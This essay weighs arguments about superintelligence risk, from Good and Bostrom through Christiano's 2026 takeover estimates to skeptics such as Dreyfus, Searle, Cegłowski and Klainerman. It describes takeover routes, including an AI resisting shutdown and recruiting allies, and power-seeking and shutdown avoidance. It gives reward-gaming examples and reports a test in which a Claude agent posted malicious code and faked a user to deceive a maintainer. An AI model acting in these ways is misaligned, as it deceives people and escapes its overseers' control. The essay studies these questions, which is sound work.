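# Why some software engineers and philosophers who work on AI doubt the risk from superintelligence

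## The argument that superintelligence is dangerous, and where skeptics reject it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. For about sixty years, some researchers have warned that such a system could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. This danger is called superintelligence risk. Proponents of the argument consider the risk a major concern, while skeptics think it is very small or very distant, or that attention is better spent elsewhere. Both camps include software engineers and philosophers who study AI.

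The argument began with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat everyone at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most people who quote Good leave out this condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and software developers soon replied to it.

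The concern is now much more urgent than it was in either man's text. In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He told the audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. According to Wells in *Driverless* (2026), he also put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

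A few days later, in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover within one year closer to 10% than to 1%. These personal estimates are well above those many proponents have given. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also gave a figure above 10%, but for an AI catastrophe at any time before 2070.

Estimates like these are hard to compare because people use the same words for different outcomes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both proponents and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" for extinction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but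 not a world where AI systems hold political control and let people live much as they please. Christiano's definition of takeover would include that world.

### The argument in five steps

There is no canonical version, and authors divide the reasoning into anything from two premises to five or more. In five steps it goes like this:

1. AI can reach human level.
2. It can then go far beyond human level, perhaps quickly.
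3. Its goals need not be good for us.
4. Most goals would lead it to seek power.
5. It could win that power in the physical world.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the usual argument for step 1: evolution produced human-level intelligence, so nothing in principle stops people from producing it artificially. For step 2, he argues that if engineers reach human level by a method they can extend, systems smarter than most people should follow, and those systems would be better than people at designing the next ones. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the speed of this progress depends on a further assumption, that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Someone can doubt this assumption and still accept that AI will pass human level slowly.

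Step 3 rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to maximize a company's revenue. Making it smarter makes it better at raising revenue. It may come to understand human morality better than its owners do, but it would use that understanding only to raise revenue. Hinton made the same point in Toronto when he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

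Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Proponents also need a reason to expect that engineers will produce systems with bad goals, and they find it in how training works. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a system for results, and the training process adjusts the system to earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe a program for a boat-racing game whose developers made the mistake of rewarding it for points, so it steered in circles collecting points and never won the race. Bad goals can also emerge when the reward is sound. In another experiment, a system learned to collect shields as protection from monsters, then kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

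Step 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose an AI's goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it pay for research assistants and computing time, and staying switched on would let it keep proving theorems. It would therefore have reason to seek both, even if nobody programmed it to value money or survival. The claim has exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

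This step assumes that AI systems will have goals and pursue them consistently, which is the first gap Grace finds in the basic case. Grace describes a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of reflexes of the form "if in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to get the house clean, or try to acquire money to help it do so. Whether advanced AI will be more like the theorem prover or the tidying machine depends on engineering and markets, and the abstract argument doesn't settle it.

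Christiano offered a recent case that supports the theorem prover argument. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. To get past a human maintainer, it set up a fake user to vouch for the code, Field reports. So an agent can use deception to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with deception. The case is weaker evidence that an agent would seek lasting power, since the task was narrow and the deception served only that task.

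For step 5, Bales and colleagues give three ways AI systems might gain power. They might be far more capable than people at useful things such as persuasion, trading or weapons design. There might be very many of them, because software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power over, as a military does when it lets software fly its drones. Christiano added a political route, which Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). An AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and spread confusion until ordinary people could not tell whether the AI, the government or a tech company was causing the trouble.

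The probability that the whole argument is true is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of being true. At 50% a step, it has about a 3% chance. Two people can therefore differ tenfold about the danger even if neither finds any single step absurd, and this probably explains more of the disagreement than either side admits.

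Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity would survive. They find four stories: the science proves too hard, the world bans the research, the AI's goals turn out compatible with ours, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence in these stories. But a skeptic who is 90% sure of one story, and 90% sure that another would hold if the first failed, is left with a risk of 1%, and neither level of confidence looks unreasonable on its face. Whether a 1% risk is "significant" when everyone's survival is at stake is a separate question. Their stronger point is that even AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous, so refuting step 2 would not fully answer the worry.

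### Five claims that people run together

In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* that AI destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative, that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, and that the subject distracts from more important things. Swoboda and colleagues quote the passage as an example of the complaint about distraction, but it contains at least two separate objections, and someone could accept either without the other. Skeptics make five distinct claims against different parts of the argument.

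| Claim | What the skeptic holds | Step rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Machines cannot think at human level, or some limit stops them soon after | 1 or 2 |
| Distant | Superintelligence may come, but too far off to plan for | None; disputes when 1 and 2 will happen |
| Weak | A very intelligent AI still could not take control from people | 5 |
| Harmless | A very intelligent AI would have decent goals, or would not seek power | 3 or 4 |
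| Not a priority | Present harms from AI deserve the attention | None |

One version of the claim that superintelligence is impossible is that the concept itself is confused. Intelligence covers learning, reasoning, language and much else, and these may not add up to one quantity that a machine could have far more of. Cappelen and colleagues take this objection seriously but note that Bostrom answers it by imagining a mind that thinks ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster.

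Some skeptics argue that superintelligence is distant, but predictions about when it will arrive have a poor record on both sides. Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected statements from skeptics who put superintelligence hundreds or thousands of years away, or who compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their main reply is that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI does, so a long wait is no reason to delay. They openly oppose the views they catalog, but this reply doesn't depend on their polemics. It is weaker if useful safety work is impossible until the systems exist, as some of the skeptics they quote maintain.

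The argument that superintelligence would be harmless has a philosophical form and a practical one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that an AI could be skilled at pursuing any goal. But they think an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that could reflect on its goals, and that such an AI would not keep a monstrous goal for long. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the practical argument that people design these systems and can design them to be safe. The standard reply is the boat race example, in which the designers also chose what to reward.

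People who say the risk is "not a priority" may accept all five steps of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their case as the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and lets technology executives dominate policy, which pulls effort away from harms such as biased systems and misinformation. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment boom, which the release of ChatGPT explains more simply, and they note that extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. These objections address the causal claim about hype, but they don't settle which harms a legislature with limited time should take up first.

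### The hardware-layer objection

Some skeptics begin from the machines. AI is software running on physical equipment, they say, and the equipment limits what it can become or do. This is the hardware-layer objection, and it has three versions:

- In the ceiling version, chips and energy cannot supply enough computation for superintelligence.
- In the dependence version, people own, power and maintain the machines and can turn them off.
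- In the engineering version, intelligence alone does not get physical things built.

The ceiling version is a reason to say "impossible" and applies to step 2, or even step 1. Chalmers allowed for it when he listed resource limitations among the things that could interrupt an intelligence explosion. The dependence and engineering versions are reasons to say "weak" and apply to step 5. The engineering version also applies to step 2 if making AI smarter requires building new factories and power stations first.

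Each version can be true or false regardless of the others. Physics might allow vast amounts of computation while people keep control of the power supply. Chips might stop improving tomorrow, but today's chips might already be enough for AI systems to copy themselves beyond anyone's reach. Building things might stay slow and expensive, but an AI might not need to build anything if it can persuade or pay the people who control what already exists. An argument that settles one version therefore doesn't settle the other two, but people easily switch between them in casual debate.

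The objection that AI depends on people, who can switch it off, is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1951 Turing wrote that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species should feel greatly humbled. Wilks quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Cappelen and colleagues argue that the more powerful the AI, the more reliable the off switch has to be, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make anything. People still raise the objection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, has separate sections headed "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body".

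### Software engineers and philosophers

The software engineers in this dispute write, run or maintain computer systems for a living, and they range from web developers to researchers who train AI models. The philosophers are academics who publish on AI, for instance on whether machines can think or what goals they might have.

The two groups are worth comparing because they know different parts of the argument well. Engineers know what systems cost to run, how they break and how much human upkeep they need, which bears on steps 1, 2 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 concern what a goal is and what it is rational to do in pursuit of one, questions philosophers have long studied. Engineers' experience, though, comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence. Philosophers' theses cover goals in general, but safety depends on the particular goals that future systems turn out to have, as the AI researcher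 Ben Goertzel has observed.

Professional training does not determine which side a person takes. Christiano helped develop methods used to train today's models and worries that their successors could be catastrophic. David Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues, also philosophers, reviewed the arguments on both sides and think the main questions remain unsettled.

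## The claim that machines cannot really think, from the 1960s to 2026

Anyone who believes that machines can never reach human level can reject the argument at step 1. Philosophers have defended this view since the 1960s, but "machines cannot think" can mean either that people have abilities no machine will ever match, or that a machine might match them all without understanding anything it does. Machines without those abilities may be too weak to threaten anyone, but a machine that lacks only understanding could still break into a power company's network if it were good enough at hacking.

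### Skill, common sense and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought machines lacked abilities that human thinking requires. His paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), compared what AI researchers had promised with what they had built. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had forecast in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Three years later, the chess program Simon wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another scientist praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD.

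Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success and then stagnation across the field, and he thought it had a single cause. The programs of the time relied on rules and facts that programmers had written out one by one. He believed that people also think in ways that nobody could write out like this. A chess player senses which part of the board matters before counting out any moves. Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential, while a program has to try them all. A listener understands an ambiguous sentence in the sense that fits the context, without running through the other senses first. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and concluded that digital computers could handle only two of them. The other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing model for those was the brain.

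In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus added that intelligence may need a body. He described someone who expects water but gets a mouthful of milk. Because of that expectation, the milk tastes like neither for a moment. People recognize things by anticipating a whole and then filling in its parts, and Dreyfus tied this anticipation to having a body that moves around and handles objects. A computer has to assemble every whole from parts already defined by someone. He argued that giving the computer wheels and mechanical arms would not help as long as it ran that kind of program.

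The argument assumes that if nobody can write the rules for a skill, no digital computer can have that skill. Modern AI has shown that this is false. A neural network is a large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples, so nobody has to write rules for recognizing a face. The computer still follows exact rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, and none of them describes a face. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that types out speech, and that further progress was unlikely, but phones now routinely transcribe speech.

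Bales and colleagues note that machine learning has moved beyond many of the approaches Dreyfus criticized. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Neural networks had overtaken people in all but problem solving, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 cast doubt on that exception too.

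Dreyfus was right about the method he attacked, since programmers never managed to write out common sense as a list of rules. His objection would also matter for safety if it were true, because a machine that could not cope with unfamiliar situations could hardly take control from people. But most of the evidence for it is gone. His point about the body holds up best for physical skill, while language models learned to converse and write software without a body. This is roughly the order Simon had expected, since he thought engineers would automate a flexible nervous system long before flexible hands and legs.

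### Behaving intelligently without understanding

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in 1980 that a machine could have every ability and still lack understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, as he retold it in *Scientific American*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. People outside hand in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes and hands back the ones the book prescribes. The people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

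Searle's argument has three premises: a computer program handles symbols purely by their form, a mind has thoughts that are about something, and handling symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to produce meaning. Together they imply that running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support. Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the baskets, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this ever since.

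Who is right hardly matters to the question of danger, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect. He nevertheless used the argument against Bostrom in an October 2014 review of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that people design them to behave as if they had a psychology, though they have none. He concluded that computers rising up to kill us of their own accord were "not a real danger". In a passage quoted in a 2022 forum thread titled *Searle vs Bostrom*, Searle conceded that appropriate behavior is enough for many purposes. But he insisted that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

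This last step fails, because proponents don't suppose that the machine is malicious. The best reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that has long warned about the risk. Searle had claimed that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of doing so. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) describes an imaginary case in which a person is trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care how good Deep Blue's moves were, not whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player. The essay also cites a real case from 2012, in which faulty trading software, with no malice, lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

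Bostrom had set the issue aside before Searle raised it. MIRI quotes a footnote in which Bostrom says it is irrelevant to his book's concerns whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Bales and colleagues likewise say that the argument about power-seeking does not assume that machines are conscious.

Searle's conclusion would matter to the question of risk if good planning required consciousness, which MIRI admits nobody can rule out. But in that case unconscious machines would plan badly, whereas the machine in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment does its job well.

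Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, argued in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) that people who expect superintelligence and people who think "true AI" is impossible are both mistaken, and described them as members of rival churches. In a fuller version of the argument published a year earlier, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he called true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because we understand so little about our own brains that nobody knows how to begin engineering it. He did not think progress with existing technology brought it any closer. In a later text, *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he put the intelligence of current and foreseeable machines at zero, the same as an abacus, so adding more of them together would still give zero.

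He also distrusted extrapolation, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. The average turkey grew from about 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and *The Economist* had jokingly calculated that at this rate turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years.

Most of the argument rests on that zero, which measures understanding. Floridi gives a quite different account of ability, saying that devices "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks, much as a dishwasher gets plates clean without washing them the way a person does. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he said that Searle's criticism still stands, and compared AI to someone assembling a million-piece jigsaw of blank white pieces by shape alone. The machine finishes the puzzle without ever seeing the picture. If the puzzle is how to design a weapon, the weapon is no less dangerous because the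 machine doesn't understand what it has made. People also don't need to understand the brain to build such a system, since engineers now train neural networks without knowing in detail how they work.

Floridi had a better point about ability. He argued that machines do well because people have filled the world with devices and data that suit them. An AI might therefore be weak wherever people had not made such changes. That is a real limit, but money, computing power and most communication are already online, and an AI seeking influence would probably start there.

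### Two arguments from mathematics

A mathematical proof that human-level AI is impossible would be much harder to dismiss than an intuition about a man in a room. In 2022 the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which claims to show this. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, set out their reasoning in detail. Reduced to essentials, the argument that Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines is this:

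1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and superintelligence is too.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when a model cannot capture it by averaging over time and space, and when its behavior depends on much more of its past than the last step or two. They say turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest examples, and that any approximate model of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially.

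Rapaport objects most strongly to the claims about what is impossible and what is the "only way". In the mathematical argument, he says, "cannot" could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no proof of their own. Instead, they describe the failures of existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out a breakthrough. They even grant that mathematicians will discover new types of models. Such models may be as unimaginable now as calculus was before Newton and Leibniz.

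Rapaport's other objection is that human-level AI doesn't require a perfect copy of the brain. People drive cars, hold conversations and get through emergencies with incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. An AI that was about as imperfect as a person would count as human-level. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

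One of their predictions already looks wrong. They held that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out, and Rapaport, who doesn't believe ChatGPT understands anything, says it arguably responds in this way. He also remarks in passing that an AI that missed puns and misjudged emergencies might still rule the world. So the part of their argument that survives, that machines will always model the world imperfectly, gives little reassurance. People trying to stop a dangerous AI would also have to rely on imperfect models of the same complex world.

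The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues offered a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal tools who can draw examples of how people behave in different situations. She needs a method that turns these examples into a program, within a set length limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would.

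Let B be the set of all possible behaviors, and let B_s be the set of behaviors that would be humanlike in situation s. A program that picked at random would choose a humanlike behavior with probability |B_s|/|B|. The engineer's program must do so with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε, where ε can be small but must not shrink too fast as the situations get longer. By the theorem, no method can find such programs in general within a feasible time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

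The proof works by contradiction. If a feasible method existed, an engineer could use it to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. An earlier theorem had shown that this is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution, and if they are right, the engineer's problem has none either. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" of human cognition.

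The weak point of the proof is the phrase "in general". Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data, meaning which pairs of situation and behavior occur and how often. The proof allows whatever distribution makes the problem hard. Human behavior has one particular, highly structured distribution, and a problem that is intractable in the worst case may be easy in the cases that occur in practice.

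To repair the proof, someone would have to define "humanlike" precisely, show that data of that kind is hard to learn from, and account for how each learning system is built to find some patterns more readily than others. Guerzhoy seems clearly right about the gap, because nothing in the proof is specific to people. If it ruled out learning human behavior, it would also rule out learning to transcribe speech, which machines already do.

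A repaired proof would still be about systems that behave like people. A dangerous AI would need to be good at tasks like finding flaws in software, and it could do them without behaving much like a person.

### After AI solved famous problems in mathematics

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. On October 6 the company released hundreds of manuscripts by AI, including work on three more of the seven problems. Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem had come true, decades after his deadline.

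The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) responded that month with *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay on what these results prove. He accepts that many of them are correct and expects machines to beat people at more and more of the tasks we use to measure intelligence. But he denies that AI has shown it can invent new concepts, or that it can keep improving itself without people.

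Klainerman's best example of a new concept comes from algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Galois's idea transformed algebra, while mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's proof. By this standard, the Navier–Stokes solution disappoints Klainerman. It relies on a specially designed outside force acting on the fluid. The prize rules allow this, but he thinks the solution teaches us little about how real fluids behave.

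Klainerman also gives a reason to expect the gap to last. Training pushes a system toward a target that people have chosen, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what target could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. This argument is the weakest part of the essay, because natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced the people who invented calculus. Selecting for a target can lead to an idea that isn't part of the target, provided the idea helps to reach it.

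His observation about data is more persuasive. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the images and hunches that came before the words. He admits in a note, though, that some systems learn from feedback on their own attempts at problems. Like Dreyfus, he believes that human thought draws on having a body, with its hunger, pain and fear.

Klainerman discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own software and tests whether the changes make it better at coding. He grants that some of these changes also make it better at finding further changes, but points out that people designed the tests and set the goals. He compares AI researchers to biologists who can make many parts of a living cell but cannot get them to sustain one another.

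Other mathematicians expect much more of AI. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

Results since the essay have made his claim about concepts harder to defend, though they don't refute it. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Later that month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, 2026). One solution is a new, efficient method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under linear constraints.

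On December 4, an OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in topology by constructing "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). These shapes are equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones.

People had posed all these problems, so the results fit Klainerman's view that AI solves ready-made questions. But a new algorithm and a new kind of sphere are inventions, and people will probably find new ideas in them. The test is whether mathematicians use those ideas elsewhere, which could take years. Galois's own work was not published until more than a decade after his death.

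There is also some evidence on how much direction the systems need. Klainerman writes that AI works best when human judgment directs it toward clearly defined tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model behind the October release received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the questions but mostly did not steer the work.

If Klainerman is right about concepts, his view matters most for step 2, because people would still set the pace wherever better AI needed a fundamentally new idea. It matters much less for the danger from AI of roughly human ability, because an AI trying to escape its developers' control would have to find flaws in existing software or win over particular people, and neither task requires a new branch of mathematics. Klainerman considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, but he accepts that failures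 of control matter and that they don't require "a machine with ambitions of its own".

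## Software developers answer Bostrom's book, 2014 to 2017

The two programmers who wrote the best-known replies to Bostrom were Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, and François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras. Both allowed that people might one day build a mind smarter than their own, but they doubted that it would rapidly make itself smarter still and then overpower everyone. They therefore mostly attacked steps 2 and 5 of the argument.

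### Cegłowski's version of the argument

Cegłowski spoke at a web developers' conference in Zagreb in October 2016 and put the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He began with a scare from 1945. Before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out that it would not, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Cegłowski granted that AI raises a similar question about a runaway reaction, and he attributed six premises to Bostrom:

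1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which people could in principle copy in electronics.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still get smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
5. An AI would work at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without relearning everything at a human pace.
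6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

MIRI answered in January 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which praised Cegłowski's summary of Bostrom's argument but corrected the sixth premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, where feasible, would help with many goals. Cegłowski's counterexample was a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. That example could refute a claim about every intelligent agent, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about many goals. MIRI took the roommate as a sign that engineers might be able to build AI with limited ambitions. It doubted they would do so by default, since companies profit from systems that solve more problems, and "maximize this" is easier to specify than "do a reasonable amount of this".

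### Cats, emus and childhood

Cegłowski called his objections to the substance of the argument "inside" arguments. The first is about the definition of "general intelligence," which can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, or the ability to predict the future. Without a definition, he said, nobody knows whether a machine could have far more of it than we do. MIRI replied that the argument doesn't need the phrase. People can build submarines and particle accelerators and mice can't, yet human brains evolved for neither task, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general. This answers the objection about definitions, but it doesn't show how far above the human level such abilities can go, which Cegłowski called an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

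Maciej Cegłowski used cats to argue that intelligence doesn't always bring power. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted successfully. Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would be in Hawking's position, because it would have to talk people into things. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could trade stocks, rent computers and hire staff, so it could pay someone to move the cat. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract reasons and respond to money and blackmail. MIRI clearly has the better argument, since an AI can try to deceive people without a body, as the Claude agent did when it invented a user to vouch for its code.

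Cegłowski has a better example in the emus, which scattered and outlasted the Australian army when it went after them with truck-mounted machine guns in the 1930s. MIRI countered that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. Rats have survived all of this, so a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee extermination. But a takeover requires only control, which people already have over the cities where rats live.

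Cegłowski thought complex minds would probably have complex goals, so an AI built to make paper clips might spend its time writing poems about them. MIRI relied on the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an agent that ranks plans by how many paper clips they should produce will build a factory instead, however sophisticated it is. But Cegłowski doubted that real AI would rank plans by a single number. MIRI's stronger objection was that complex goals need not be humane, so complexity would not make anyone safe even if Cegłowski was right about it.

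Cegłowski also argued that intelligent creatures need a long childhood, so an AI would have to learn from the world and from people, at their pace, and we might have to babysit it for decades. In response, MIRI calculated that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has about 100,000 patient visits. Britain's National Health Service sees roughly that many people in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of one doctor's practice.

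MIRI's argument is much stronger here too, at least where someone has recorded the experience. Records of other doctors' decisions are less useful to a system that must learn by trying things itself, and for such a system Cegłowski's point about pace still had some merit in 2017.

His argument about how AI works was stronger. The successes of the time came from training fairly simple neural networks on large amounts of data, and nobody understood the inside of a trained network well enough to find a part to adjust. He mocked the idea that an AI could redesign itself with a story about a joke-telling robot that spends a weekend improving itself, until on Monday its first joke makes the researchers die laughing. MIRI suggested that an AI might find a faster way to do its arithmetic, patch itself and restart, but this would only make the same network run faster. MIRI also mentioned better learning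 algorithms. These would be a real improvement, but a network would normally have to be retrained to use one. That makes such a change over a weekend implausible, but doesn't rule out a slower cycle of self-improvement.

One of his arguments supports the other side better than his own. He said that people who can't build a secure webcam will never write a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. MIRI agreed, and called this a good reason not to try writing one. It preferred to give AI limited tasks and make it easy to correct. But if engineers are that bad at getting things right, a powerful AI is more dangerous.

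He also compared our understanding of minds to the alchemists' understanding of matter. But as he noted, physicists later achieved the alchemists' goal of turning one element into another, and the same science produced a metal of which two handfuls can destroy a city. An alchemist who worried that the work might lead to something dangerous would have been right, even without knowing the details.

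### Is it evidence that believers look like a cult?

Cegłowski thought that even someone who could find no flaw in the argument should hesitate. He gave the example of people in funny robes who come to your door and, within an hour, convince you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. An outsider would see that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and would conclude that they are probably a cult. He saw similar signs in people who fear superintelligence, and called their belief a religion for atheists in which people imagine building a god. He said they multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical stakes, expect technology to make them immortal and urgently need money.

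MIRI replied that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. It also argued that a government should not decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

A fact about people who believe in the danger is evidence against it only if that fact would be less likely if the danger were real. Most of the facts Cegłowski cites don't meet this condition, because if superintelligence did threaten everyone, the people who had noticed would still talk about enormous stakes, feel urgency and ask for money. His complaint that the industry is full of rich men who "think they are Batman" is a good reason to limit their power, which was a large part of his purpose, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would do.

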